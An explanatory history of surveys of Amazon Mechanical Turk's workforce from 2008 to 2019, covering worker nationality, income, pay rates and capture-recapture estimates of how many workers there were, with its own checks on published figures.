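# Who worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk: surveys of the workforce, 2008 to 2026

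## 2005 to 2008: the platform and the first surveys of its workers

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was an online marketplace where people did small tasks for small payments, such as labelling an image, transcribing a few minutes of audio or filling in a questionnaire. Amazon announced a test version on 2 November 2005, according to the AWS blog post *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk*, and closed the site permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. The name came from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Requesters, who included companies and researchers, posted the tasks and paid the workers, many of whom called themselves Turkers. Amazon never published a demographic profile of the workers. Most information about them comes from outside researchers, who usually posted a questionnaire on MTurk and paid workers to answer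 it.

### How the marketplace worked

The unit of work was the HIT, short for Human Intelligence Task. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, who worked at Amazon, described the process in ACM Queue (2006). A requester designed the HIT, set a price of one cent or more, and decided how many different workers should do it. The requester could also require qualifications, such as a test of French or a minimum record of accepted work. Before the HIT was posted, the requester deposited the workers' pay plus a 10 percent fee for Amazon. Workers browsed the list, chose a HIT, did it and submitted the result. The system let each worker do a given HIT only once, so a requester who didn't trust a single answer could pay five workers and take the majority answer.

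The requester then either approved the work, which released the money, or rejected it, which left the worker unpaid. Most decisions came within two weeks, according to *Getting Started* (2008), a worker's guide for newcomers, and Amazon automatically approved anything a requester had ignored for 30 days. The advance deposit, which Barr and Cabrera present as a protection against requesters who would take work without paying, ensured that there was money in the account, but a requester could still reject good work. Kristy Milland, a worker in Toronto, told Salon (2006) that she had no recourse when a requester did this. In a full eight-hour day, she could earn $30 by checking 1,000 photographs of businesses at 3 cents each.

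### Why outsiders did the counting

Requesters did not need to know a worker's name or address, and usually didn't. Amazon knew more, but when a reporter asked how many people made a living on MTurk, a company representative replied that it collected no demographic data on workers except the country they lived in (Guarino, *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?*, on the news site Inverse). If that was accurate, Amazon had no data on workers' ages, incomes or schooling to release.

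Amazon did have information on workers' countries, and every worker's account carried a location qualification that requesters could filter by, but the public figures were only totals. According to a company release of May 2007, carried by the Indian news site Oneindia as *Amazon Mechanical Turk announces Rupee payment option* (2007), the platform had more than 100,000 workers from more than 100 countries. These figures don't show how many workers were in each country, so the workforce could have been 95 percent American or 95 percent Indian.

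### How a survey became a statistic

Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010), in *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher posts a HIT with a title such as "Take a short research survey about Mechanical Turk workers", sets the pay, and chooses a closing date or a maximum number of respondents. An interested worker follows a link to a questionnaire on another website, completes it, and receives a code to enter into MTurk for payment. The researcher discards unusable responses and counts the rest. If 76 of every 100 respondents say they live in the United States, the published figure is 76 percent.

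That number describes the respondents. It describes the workforce only if all kinds of workers were equally likely to respond. The probability that a given worker takes a given survey in a given period is the worker's participation propensity. Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the workforce and its members have propensity *p*, while everyone else has propensity *q*. The group's expected share of the respondents is then

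*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

If half of a workforce is American, and Americans are three times as likely as others to answer a survey, about 75 percent of the respondents will be American. Recruiting ten thousand people instead of three hundred will not correct this error, because a larger sample only makes the result more likely to be close to 75 percent.

Several things could make *p* and *q* differ. The most obvious is self-selection, since a survey includes only people who choose to take it. In November 2009, 54.2 percent of respondents to a survey by Ross and colleagues said they completed surveys more often than other kinds of task on MTurk. These respondents were significantly more likely to be American and to report higher incomes than those who mostly did other work, but the two groups were similar in age, sex and education. Ross and colleagues concluded that self-selection had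 not driven their results, partly because they paid about $3 an hour when workers typically earned about $2. But they compared only frequent and occasional survey-takers, so workers who never take surveys were missing from both groups.

Pay also affects who responds. A worker trying to earn as much as possible will skip a one-cent questionnaire, while someone filling an idle evening may take it. Filters limit who can respond at all. By default, MTurk offered a HIT only to workers who had had at least 95 percent of their past submissions approved, and Ross and colleagues turned that restriction off to include the rest. Filtering workers by country would predetermine a survey's results on where they live.

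*A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) tested whether the day and hour of posting affected who responded. The hour could matter because most people in India are asleep during much of the American working day, and new HITs quickly pushed older ones down the list. For a week in August 2014, the researchers posted the same questionnaire at about 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening, taking 50 responses each time. Respondents' country, age, income and education did not differ significantly by day or hour. The share of women did differ by day; it was 44 percent on the Thursday and 64 percent on the Saturday.

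Neither part of that result is very strong. Each day yielded only 64 to 80 usable responses, so the Indian share could range from 8 to 22 percent without the difference being statistically significant. Five characteristics were compared across both days and hours, so a result at the reported level (p = 0.03) would occur by chance about one time in four. It was safer to leave a survey open for longer.

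Finally, researchers had to trust workers' answers. Workers might lie, or might say what they thought the requester wanted to hear for fear of having their work rejected. Ipeirotis, in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, argued that workers had no incentive to lie in such a survey, which seems fair when everyone gets the same pay whatever they answer. Researchers could partly check only one item, the worker's country. David Rand, cited in *Study of daily sample composition*, compared the countries workers gave with the locations of their IP addresses and found that they matched in 97.2 percent of cases.

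### The surveys of March and November 2008

From the start, MTurk had a reputation for exploiting the poor. Salon's reporter summed up the view of Marcus Courtney, a union organiser for technology workers, as a "virtual sweatshop", and asked who would work for a cent. Many people supposed that the workers were poor people in developing countries. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University's business school, disagreed. In *Mechanical Turk* (2008), a blog post of 19 March, he called the sweatshop picture a common misbelief and complained that it scared researchers away from the site, because they expected bad work or unrepresentative subjects. He had been running research tasks on MTurk himself, so he had some interest in who its workers were.

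Ipeirotis's March survey had 300 respondents. Three-quarters lived in the United States, and about 82 percent lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Four months later, researchers at PARC, a Californian laboratory, were discussing the results in the comments under *Mechanical Turk demographics* (2008). Ipeirotis joined in and said that if he did the survey again, he would run it for longer and ask more people. His November survey had 1,010 respondents. Ross and colleagues, who later continued the series, preserve most of the details of the November survey.

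| | March 2008 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 300 | 1,010 |
| Country | US 76.25%, India 8.03%, UK 3.34%, Canada 2.34% | India 5% |
| Sex | Slightly more women than men | US: 72% women; India: 25% women |
| Age | Many young people | Average 32.9 (US 33.6, India 28.5) |
| Education | Over half with a bachelor's degree, roughly 20% more with a higher one | US: 32% bachelor's, 11% graduate; India: 69% bachelor's, 29% graduate |
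| Median annual income | $25,000–40,000 | $40,000–60,000 |
| In the lowest income bracket (under $10,000 or $15,000) | 16% | 10% |

The earlier sample of 300 included 24 Indians (8 percent), and the November sample of 1,010 included about 50 (5 percent), so the November figures for Indian men and graduates are based on only about 50 people. Even if both samples had been random, the drop in the Indian share from 8 to 5 percent could have been due to chance.

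The education figures are harder to reconcile. About 70 percent of the March respondents had a degree, compared with 43 percent of the Americans in November, and there were too few Indian respondents to explain a gap that wide. The March figure is one reader's estimate from a chart, which may explain part of the gap. Any remaining difference comes from how the two surveys asked the question or who responded.

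That reader, a commenter on the PARC post, objected to Ipeirotis's claim that the workers' education was close to that of the American population, since only about 26 percent of Americans had a college degree. Ipeirotis replied that the right comparison was with Americans who were online, who were younger and better educated. The workers differed from that group too. Looking back on the early surveys, he reported that 54 percent of workers were between 21 and 35, compared with 22 percent of Americans online. Women made up 70 percent of workers, compared with half of Americans online, and about 55 percent of workers had no children, compared with 40 percent. The workers were also somewhat poorer on the whole, with 65 percent living in households with an income under $60,000, compared with 45 percent of Americans online.

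The surveys are good evidence against the sweatshop belief on where workers lived, but weaker evidence on whether they were poor. If only half the workforce had been American, Americans would have had to be more than three times as likely as everyone else to take the March survey to produce its result. They were probably somewhat more likely to take it, given what Ross and colleagues found about habitual survey-takers, but a threefold difference is very large. Ross and colleagues also believed that Ipeirotis had paid one cent per response, which would have put off the people who needed the money. The comfortable median incomes in the surveys are therefore probably too high.

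The evidence on motives came mainly from a separate survey, earlier in 2008 or just before, in which Ipeirotis asked workers to explain in their own words why they took part. He hired two freelance coders, who agreed on nine categories, and then paid a new group of workers to assign each reply to one or more of them. The results appeared that September in *Why People Participate on Mechanical Turk, Now Tabulated* (2008). Income for things like bills, petrol and groceries was the most common reason, at 49 percent, followed by fun or interest at 42, pocket money at 34 and killing time at 20.5. Fourteen percent called it a fruitful way to spend free time, and only 3.5 percent mentioned being unemployed or having no regular job.

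Readers tended to remember the workers who did HITs for fun. In *Amazon Mechanical Turk for Data Entry Tasks*, Eggers (2009) told other academics that a large majority of the workers were "bored Americans" who did HITs as an alternative to television. Some workers certainly fit that description. Curtis Taylor, a corporate trainer from Indiana, told Salon in 2006 that he worked on MTurk in hotel rooms to "goof off" and would quit when it stopped being entertaining. But the description doesn't account for the nearly half of Ipeirotis's respondents who mentioned income for ordinary expenses.

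### Cash for Americans, gift cards for others

Ipeirotis attributed the American majority among workers to Amazon's payment rules. Amazon paid cash only into US bank accounts, and workers without one received their earnings as Amazon.com credit.

The credit was awkward to use outside the United States. *Getting Started* warned foreign workers that they could not move it to Amazon's British or German sites and would have to find sellers on the American site who shipped abroad. In late 2007 a worker near Hamburg complained, in the comments under Ask Bob Rankin's *Mechanical Turk*, that a month of work might earn $20 and that postage would use up much of it. A Canadian who commented later was content with being paid in credit, since shipping to Canada was easier and he only wanted DVDs and books.

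A rule like this can produce a lopsided workforce without a great difference in persistence. If equal numbers of people inside and outside the United States tried MTurk, and the foreigners were a third as likely as the Americans to keep working once they learned how they would be paid, three-quarters of the remaining workers would be American. Any figure from a quarter to about two-fifths gives an American share within the range of 70 to 80 percent that Ipeirotis reported as typical of the period. The rule was surely not the only cause, since MTurk was an American site and a questionnaire in English favours people who read English easily. But it also affected which foreigners stayed. Store credit is nearly useless to someone who needs to pay rent rather than buy DVDs, so the workers whom the sweatshop critics had in mind had the least reason to stay.

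The one exception was India, where Amazon began offering workers payment in rupees in May 2007, before both surveys, according to Oneindia. The lack of a cash option therefore cannot by itself explain why Indians were still only 5 to 8 percent of respondents in 2008.

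## 2009 to 2010: the rise of the Indian workforce

Indians made up 5 percent of respondents to Ipeirotis's survey in November 2008 and 36 percent of respondents to a similar survey by Ross and colleagues a year later. Ipeirotis attributed the increase to Amazon having "recently" begun to pay workers in India in rupees. The new form of payment probably did contribute, but it was introduced earlier than "recently" suggests.

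### Payment in rupees

Amazon had announced the rupee option on 4 May 2007, before Ipeirotis's two surveys of 2008. In the release, which Oneindia carried, MTurk's director, Peter Cohen, said he hoped to see "lots of people in India joining". The worker near Hamburg who complained about store credit under Ask Bob Rankin's *Mechanical Turk* also mentioned that Indians could get a rupee cheque, so the option was available by the end of 2007.

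*Make Money by Completing Tasks in Mturk* (2009), a blog post that reproduces Amazon's help pages, describes how workers in India collected their cash. A worker had to send a date of birth, the number of a passport, voter card or tax card, and a scan of the document. Once Amazon had verified these, the worker could request a withdrawal, and Amazon mailed a cheque. Many people may have waited until they knew someone whose cheque had arrived. That would explain the delay of almost two years between the rule and the rise in Indian workers, but it is a guess.

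In his blog post *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), Ipeirotis also pointed to the recession, which had left many people at home and short of cash. This may explain why more people tried MTurk, but not why so many of them were Indian, since Americans were losing jobs too, and an influx of Americans would have lowered the Indian share.

The best evidence that payment in rupees mattered is that countries other than the United States and India together supplied just 19 percent of Ipeirotis's respondents in February 2010. Wages were also low in the Philippines, and many people there also read English, but Filipino workers could get only gift certificates. *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, a later paper on MTurk, likewise suggests that payment options were part of the reason most workers lived in the United States and India. Cash seems to have been necessary for a large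 Indian workforce, but it doesn't explain when that workforce grew.

### Six samples over twenty months

Ross and colleagues combined Ipeirotis's two surveys with four of their own. The methods of recruitment varied.

| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 (Ipeirotis) | 300 | Up to a maximum number |
| November 2008 (Ipeirotis) | 1,010 | Up to a maximum number |
| February 2009 | 878 | Three one-week surveys in a row, at rising pay |
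| May 2009 | 512 | Up to a maximum number, over a few days |
| August 2009 | 578 | Open for one week |
| November 2009 | 733 | Open for one week |

The Ross group's standard survey paid 10 cents, took about two minutes, and was open to workers with any approval rate. The group has no country figures for February 2009, so the series doesn't show what happened between November 2008 and May 2009.

The survey method also changed during that gap. Ross and colleagues paid ten cents and believed that Ipeirotis had paid one. If Indian workers cared more about pay than Americans did, the better-paid survey would have drawn more of them even from an unchanged workforce. But nine extra cents can hardly explain the whole rise. For the Indian share of respondents to go from 5 to 36 percent without any change in the workforce, Indians' likelihood of taking the survey, relative to everyone else's, would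 have had to rise more than tenfold. Ross and colleagues also found the same trend, "if perhaps less dramatically", in their last three surveys, which used nearly identical methods.

The rise in India's share is much more likely to have come from a large number of Indians joining than from other workers leaving. For departures alone to produce it, about nine in ten of the workers outside India would have had to quit within a year.

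They differed from the American workers in almost every respect that the survey of November 2009 covered:

| November 2009 | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 35.4 | 26.4 |
| Sex | 63% women, 37% men | 34% women, 66% men |
| Education | 38% bachelor's, 17% graduate degree | 45% bachelor's, 21% graduate degree |
| Average hourly earnings on MTurk | $2.30 | $1.58 |
| Sometimes or always needed MTurk "to make basic ends meet" | About 14% | About 27% |

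Ross and colleagues suggested that Indians earned less per hour because requesters often closed the best-paying HITs to workers outside certain countries. The hourly figures are rough because respondents picked ranges for their weekly hours and earnings, and the researchers used the middle of each range.

Indian respondents were also less likely than Americans to call themselves unemployed (around 25 percent, compared with 35 percent). The authors were wary of this result because Indians might have been more reluctant to say they were unemployed, or might have counted MTurk as a part-time job.

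### Why the average worker changed

By November 2009, respondents were younger and poorer on average than a year earlier, and a larger share were male. Ross and colleagues argued that this was because the mix of countries had changed, not because more young, poor American men had joined MTurk. This is a composition effect, in which a group's average changes because the relative sizes of its subgroups change, even if the people within each subgroup are no different.

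Age is the clearest case. The average age of all respondents fell from 32.9 to 31.6 over the year, while the average for Americans rose from 33.6 to 35.4. If we assume, for simplicity, that everyone outside India had the same average age as the Americans, the overall average in November 2009 would have been about 35 had the Indian share stayed at 5 percent. With the share at 36 percent, it comes to about 32, close to the actual 31.6.

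The same reasoning works for income. Nearly a third of all respondents in November 2009 reported a household income under $10,000 a year. *Evaluating and Improving the Usability of Mechanical Turk for Low-Income Workers* (Khanna, Ratan and colleagues, 2010), a study of MTurk in India, gives the figure for the Indian respondents as 64 percent. Indians therefore contributed about 23 percentage points of the total, and roughly 15 percent of the other respondents had incomes below $10,000. In the two surveys of 2008, 16 and 10 percent of respondents were in the lowest income bracket. These figures show little sign that many more poor Americans had joined.

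The argument that the growing share of Indians changed the makeup of the workforce is weaker for sex. Ross and colleagues wrote that the change did not come from more American men using the system, but in their own table men rose from 28 to 37 percent of the American respondents. If everyone outside India had the American sex ratio, the male share of the whole sample would have risen from about 30 to 47 percent. If Indians had stayed at 5 percent of respondents, it would have reached 38 percent, so the country mix accounts for 9 of the 17 points. Changing the country mix before the sex ratios, instead of after, raises that to about 15 points, so the mix explains at least half of the rise but perhaps not all of it.

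Even the increase in men's share of the American workers may be partly an artefact. Most of it came between November 2008 and May 2009, when the surveyors and the pay changed. In the three surveys that followed, men made up 34, 31 and 37 percent of the Americans, with little clear trend.

The paper's main conclusions are about country and income, the two traits on which frequent survey-takers differed most clearly from other respondents in the paper's self-selection test (p < 0.005 for both). This bias probably made the survey understate its conclusions, since the frequent survey-takers were richer and more often American. Long English questionnaires may be harder for people who speak English as a second language, which could explain the difference. The test could not cover workers who never took surveys. If they differed from frequent survey-takers in the same direction as the other respondents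 did, the true Indian share was higher than 36 percent.

### Two surveys in February 2010

Ipeirotis ran a new survey over three weeks in February 2010. He paid 10 cents for about three minutes' work and collected 1,000 responses from 66 countries. Of the respondents, 46.8 percent lived in the United States, 34.0 percent in India and 19.2 percent elsewhere.

The abstract of the same paper gives "approximately" 50 percent for the United States and 40 percent for India, and later writers repeated those numbers. The U.S. figure is a fair rounding, but the figure for India is too high, since Ipeirotis found 34 percent. Together they leave only 10 percent for the rest of the world, about half of what he found.

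The Ross group also ran a survey that month. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) reported in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* that 46 percent of the respondents were Indian and 39 percent American. Indians therefore led by 7 percentage points in this survey, while Americans led by 13 in the other survey from the same month.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. Ipeirotis had 1,000 respondents, so his figure for India has a margin of sampling error of about 3 points either way. Silberman and colleagues don't give their sample size, but chance could comfortably account for the gap only if they had about 70 respondents or fewer, and each of the group's 2009 surveys had at least 500.

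However, a modest difference in who responded could reconcile the two results. They would fit the same workforce if Indians were 1.6 times as likely, relative to Americans, to take one survey as the other. Several details could have had that effect. Ipeirotis titled his HIT "Answer a short survey about your MTurk participation", while the Ross group had earlier advertised a "research survey". His survey stayed open for three weeks, while the group's last two surveys of 2009 had each run for one. Ipeirotis also doesn't say whether he lifted MTurk's default requirement of a 95 percent approval rate, as the Ross group had done in 2009. If he kept it, he would have excluded some workers, and more of them may have been Indian.

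These surveys were therefore much less precise than their sample sizes imply. In early 2010, somewhere between a third and a half of the people who answered such surveys were Indian, and nobody knew whether Indians or Americans were the larger group. The gap of 12 points is still far smaller than the rise of 31 points since November 2008, so the Indian share clearly rose. Trends over a few months are much less certain. The Ross group's increase from 36 percent in November to 46 percent in February suggests rapid growth, but comparing its November figure with Ipeirotis's 34 percent suggests that growth had stopped.

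The two teams agreed much more closely on how Indians and Americans differed. Ipeirotis also found that most American workers were women, that most Indian workers were men, and that the Indians were younger. Most workers in both countries had no children, but Indians tended to live in larger households, so a given household income had to support more people. More than 55 percent of the Indians reported a household income under $10,000, while 66.7 percent of the Americans reported one under $60,000. The American figure is almost the same as the 65 percent Ipeirotis gave for workers in the early surveys, which is further evidence that the American workers had not become much poorer.

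Ipeirotis let respondents tick any of six reasons for working on MTurk, and very few Indians ticked "To kill time". Silberman and colleagues, who used his data, reported that 25 percent of the Indians and 13 percent of the Americans said MTurk was their primary source of income. Ross and colleagues had asked a different question, whether respondents needed the money for basic expenses, and found similar shares.

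The phrase "primary source of income" is a little too strong for what the survey asked. The box read 'For "primary" income purposes', with petrol, bills and groceries as examples, so someone with a salary who bought groceries with MTurk earnings could reasonably have ticked it. The percentages are also hard to compare with those from 2008, when 49 percent of workers gave reasons of this kind in their own words and other people sorted the replies. The change from free text to tick boxes is a more likely cause of the difference than workers coming to depend less on MTurk, since more of them had low incomes than before.

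Few respondents worked close to full time. Ipeirotis found that most workers spent a day or less a week on MTurk, completed 20 to 100 HITs and often earned less than $20, with no significant difference between the countries. A few did thousands of HITs and made more than $1,000 a month. In the Ross group's surveys, a steady 18 percent worked more than 15 hours a week.

### Indian pay and the minimum wage

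Ross and colleagues were wrong by a wide margin when they wrote that Indian workers on MTurk earned, on average, only about 75 percent of the Indian minimum wage.

The average MTurk rate of $1.58 an hour was about 74 rupees, or 588 rupees for eight hours, at the average exchange rate for November 2009 of 46.53 rupees to the dollar in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2009). India's states set the binding minimum wages, but the central government recommended a national floor, which rose from 80 to 100 rupees a day on 1 November 2009, according to the Lok Sabha's *Increase in NFLM Wages* (2010), a minister's written answer to the lower house of parliament. Eight hours at the average MTurk rate would have paid nearly six times the new floor.

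Delhi's legal minimums were higher than the national floor, but they don't support the claim either. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wages in Delhi* lists 3,972 rupees a month for unskilled workers in September 2009 and 4,732 for clerical staff with degrees. Assuming 26 eight-hour days a month, the clerical minimum comes to about 23 rupees an hour, less than a third of the MTurk average.

Ross and colleagues probably made the error by dividing an hour's pay on MTurk by a day's pay in India. India's national minimum wage was 100 rupees a day, or $2.15, and $1.58 an hour is 74 percent of that figure. Unlike the Indian workers, the Americans did earn less than their country's minimum wage. They made $2.30 an hour, less than a third of the federal minimum of $7.25.

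Few people made a good living on MTurk, even at a good hourly rate, because few could get, or chose to do, eight hours of paid HITs a day. In July 2010 Khanna and colleagues surveyed 200 Indian workers on MTurk, asking about monthly income in rupees and schooling in Indian terms. The median respondent earned $8 a week from MTurk, or about 1,600 rupees a month, well under half of Delhi's minimum wage for unskilled work. Even so, that was 15 percent of the median respondent's personal income, and 88 percent of respondents said earning money was their main motive. A 26-year-old graduate in Kolkata who had failed to find a job was living mainly on the $155 a month he or she earned from HITs.

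These workers were poor by American standards, but most were comfortably off by Indian ones. Their median household income was $5,300 a year, and more than a quarter owned a car. Close to 80 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 6 percent of working-age Indians. Some 92 percent had a computer and an internet connection at home, at a time when fewer than a tenth of Indian homes had a computer. Khanna and colleagues were interested in people such as drivers, security guards and cleaners, who had finished 10 to 12 years of school and earned less than $1,700 a year. This group made up 13 percent of India's labour force but less than 3 percent of the respondents.

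Survey bias may account for some of that shortage, since a questionnaire in English favours the educated. But Khanna and colleagues found that people from this group could barely use the site. They watched seven office support workers who had never tried MTurk attempt HITs. One mistook a photograph of a Western kitchen for a bedroom or drawing room because it showed no vegetables or gas stove. Some did the work without first clicking the button to accept the HIT, so they could not be paid. In a larger test with 49 low-income workers, nobody who used the original interface labelled any images correctly. With a simpler layout, and simpler instructions in their own language, participants labelled 66 percent of the images correctly on average.

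## 2011 to 2019: how many workers there were, and how few did most of the work

The surveys up to 2010 gave percentages, which don't show how many workers there were. The only official total was Amazon's count of registered workers. It included everyone who had ever opened a worker account, even people who never came back, so it was a poor guide to how many were working. Ross and colleagues gave the total as more than 400,000 in 2010. By 2011 it had passed 500,000, and Amazon was still advertising "more than 500,000" in August 2017, according to *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018).

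Journalists often treated the 500,000 registered workers as active. In March 2013 The New York Times credited Ipeirotis with an estimate of "500,000 active workers", in a passage excerpted on NYU Stern's *Prof. Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk* (2013). The same sentence gave the loosely rounded country shares from the abstract of his 2010 paper. Guarino wrote that, given average earnings of $20 to $300 a year, the best estimate was 500,000 part-time workers. That argument looks circular, because dividing Ipeirotis's estimate of the money passing through MTurk each year, $10 million to $150 million, by 500,000 gives exactly those earnings. Pew Research Center was more careful, and noted that not all of the registered workers were active.

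### Dividing the HITs among the workers

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, estimated how many people were actually doing HITs by dividing the number of HITs done in a week by the number an average worker did.

Fort and colleagues estimated how much the average worker did from Ipeirotis's survey of February 2010. Its 1,000 respondents reported doing between 138,654 and 395,106 HITs a week in total, a wide range because respondents gave their activity in brackets. To estimate the total for all of MTurk, Fort and colleagues started with 700,000 HITs a week, a figure from Ipeirotis's Mechanical Turk Tracker, a program that recorded the HITs on the site every hour. But the tracker missed HITs that workers finished within the hour, and it couldn't detect when several workers did the same HIT. Ipeirotis suggested multiplying by 1.7 to correct for the first problem and by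 5 for the second, which makes 5.95 million. That much work would take 15,059 workers doing about 395 HITs a week each, or 42,912 doing about 139.

Fort and colleagues called the 5.95 million "conjectural", and both multipliers were guesses that Ipeirotis had offered in the comments on his blog. The 1.7 multiplier may also be a mistake. A footnote appears to put the share of posted HITs that the tracker missed at about 70 percent. If so, the tracker recorded only 30 percent, the multiplier should have been 3.3, and the range becomes roughly 30,000 to 84,000 workers. The survey input probably made the estimate too low as well, because people who do a lot of HITs come across more surveys, so the respondents were likely busier than the average worker.

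The paper's best-known figure is that 3,011 to 8,582 workers did 80 percent of the HITs. Fort and colleagues calculated it by taking a fifth of the total number of workers, using a rule from a blog post that the most active 20 percent of workers did 80 percent of the work.

### Catching the same workers twice

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by capture-recapture. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method works on any population whose members an observer can recognise. Requesters could use it to estimate the number of MTurk workers because MTurk gave each worker a permanent ID.

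Difallah and colleagues used it on the tracker survey, which Ipeirotis's group began posting on 26 March 2015. The group posted a new HIT every 15 minutes, and only one worker could take each HIT. It paid 5 cents for about 30 seconds of questions on sex, year of birth, marital status, household and location. Each worker could answer once every 30 days. By the end of July 2017, the group had 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers.

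In April 2015, 2,812 workers took the survey. In June there were 2,828, of whom 593 had also taken it in April. So about 21 percent of the June respondents were "marked", and the April respondents should have been about 21 percent of the workforce. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples and *m* is the overlap, the estimated population is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 2,812 × 2,828 / 593 ≈ 13,410.

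The formula assumes that nobody leaves between the two samples and that every worker is equally likely to be sampled, but neither was true of MTurk.

### The pool that one laboratory could reach

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) had already published a much-quoted capture-recapture estimate in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*. They pooled the records of seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, for which 33,408 workers had completed 114,460 sessions, mostly short experiments, between January 2012 and March 2015. They treated each quarter as one round of capture and used a model that allows workers to arrive and leave. They estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter, and that all seven together could reach about 11,800. About 26 percent of a laboratory's pool left each quarter,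 a rate at which half the pool would be gone in about seven months.

The estimate of 7,300 workers did not cover everyone on MTurk. It depended on how a laboratory recruited, and only one of the seven laboratories took many workers from outside the United States. Estimates ranged from 3,400 workers for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. Higher pay didn't enlarge the pool. The estimate was 8,400 at the lowest hourly rates and 6,200 at the highest, perhaps because the most active workers took the well-paid HITs before anyone else saw them.

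A laboratory could also reach many more than 7,300 workers. In the spring of 2015, two researchers each ran a large survey of Americans for about six weeks, and one survey alone drew 9,950 workers. The overlap between the two surveys gave an estimate of 16,306 workers.

Stewart and colleagues knew that some workers took part unusually often, so they repeated their analysis without anyone who had appeared in 10 or more of the 13 quarters. The estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. They reported that the excluded workers were 34 percent of the total, but this is impossible because over 11,000 people would have had at least ten sessions each, leaving fewer than 1,000 sessions for the other 22,000 workers. The true share must have been smaller. The result is only partly reassuring, because however many workers they removed, the rest could still differ widely in how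 often they took part.

### The workers who almost never responded

Difallah and colleagues first corrected for workers leaving. They compared 100,000 random pairs of 30-day periods and found that the estimate rose as the two periods got further apart. Departures would have this effect, because a marked worker who has left can't be caught again, so the overlap shrinks and *N* comes out too large. Assuming a constant departure rate, they estimated a half-life of 404 days. At that rate, about 10 percent of the workers left between April and June 2015, which lowers the estimate for that period from 13,410 to about 12,100. The corrected estimate averaged about 12,000 over the whole survey.

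The half-life is nearly twice as long as Stewart and colleagues found. Most of the difference may be due to workers who got bored with one laboratory's experiments and left its pool but stayed on MTurk.

The assumption of equal catchability, meaning that every worker was equally likely to respond, was a more serious problem. If it had held for 12,000 workers, each would have had about a one-in-four chance of responding in any month, and someone who stayed for all 28 months would have responded about seven times. The actual average was about two. Turnover accounts for some of the difference, but a group of workers also responded far more often than chance would explain.

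To see what this does to the estimate, let *a* be a worker's participation propensity, with average E[*a*] and variance Var[*a*] across the *N* workers. Someone with twice the average propensity is twice as likely to be in a sample, so a worker's chance of being in the first is roughly *n*₁*a* / (*N*E[*a*]). The chance of being in both samples is the product of two such terms, and therefore contains *a*². Summing over all the workers gives the expected overlap:

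*m* = (*n*₁*n*₂ / *N*) × E[*a*²] / E[*a*]² = (*n*₁*n*₂ / *N*) × (1 + Var[*a*] / E[*a*]²).

If everyone has the same propensity *a*, the variance is zero and the simple formula is right. Otherwise, the workers who respond most readily tend to appear in both samples, which inflates the overlap and makes the simple estimate too small by a factor of 1 + Var[*a*] / E[*a*]². The factor is 1.33 for propensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it can reach 20 when most people hardly ever respond and a few respond often.

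Difallah and colleagues therefore needed to know how much workers' propensities to respond varied. They counted the workers who had responded once, twice and so on, and used the counts to fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The best fit had parameters 0.29 and 20.9. It implies that the average worker had a 1.4 percent chance of responding in a given month, and that about 78 percent of workers never responded in 28 months. The 39,461 people who did respond would then be 22.07 percent of all workers, for a total of about 178,800.

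More than three-quarters of those 178,800 workers are people the survey never reached. Their estimated number depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where the data can't test it. Two other methods gave lower totals. One, which yields only a lower bound, gave 97,579. The other sorted workers into three groups with different propensities and gave 125,000 to 130,000, but its results changed with the number of groups. "About 100,000 or more" is a much safer estimate than 178,800.

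All of these totals also count everyone who was available at some point in the 28 months, and far fewer were available at once. Multiplying the 12,000 by the fitted curve's undercount factor of about 4.2 would give roughly 51,000 workers at one time. If arrivals balanced departures, a half-life of 404 days would bring the total over the whole period to about 126,000. This is a rough calculation that Difallah and colleagues don't make, and 51,000 may well be too high because their Beta model doesn't include departures. It treats a worker who quit after a month as one who stayed and rarely responded.

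Difallah and colleagues called Stewart and colleagues' estimate of 7,300 workers incorrect. They had a point that workers differ in how likely they are to take part, which would have made the estimate too low. But the 7,300 were the workers one laboratory could reach in three months, while Difallah and colleagues' estimate of 178,800 covered everyone available over 28 months. That difference could explain most of the gap.

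### Were only 2,450 workers active at a time?

Difallah and colleagues also concluded that about 2,450 workers were available "at any given time". They multiplied 178,800 by the average propensity, which in their model is the chance that a worker takes their survey in a 30-day period. The product is therefore the number of respondents the model predicts per 30 days, not the number of workers available at any given time.

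It is probably not a good measure of the supply of workers either. The researchers offered one place in the survey every 15 minutes, which makes 96 a day, or 2,880 in 30 days. The survey had 2,812 respondents in April 2015 and 2,828 in June. Over the full 859 days, there would have been about 82,500 places, slightly fewer than the 84,511 responses, so workers filled practically every place. If the researchers had offered places twice as often, they might have had nearly twice as many respondents, and the same multiplication would have produced nearly 5,000 "available" workers.

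The figure of 2,450 could still be about right, by luck, as a count of people working at the same moment. Guarino reports spending of $10 million to $150 million a year, which at $2.30 an hour, the average American rate in 2009, would have paid for 500 to 7,400 people working around the clock. That range is too wide to be much of a check on the figure, and it is based on another of Ipeirotis's estimates. By November 2019 The New York Times was reporting his view that there were 100,000 to 200,000 workers, with several thousand doing tasks at any moment, according to an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk is mentioned* (2019).

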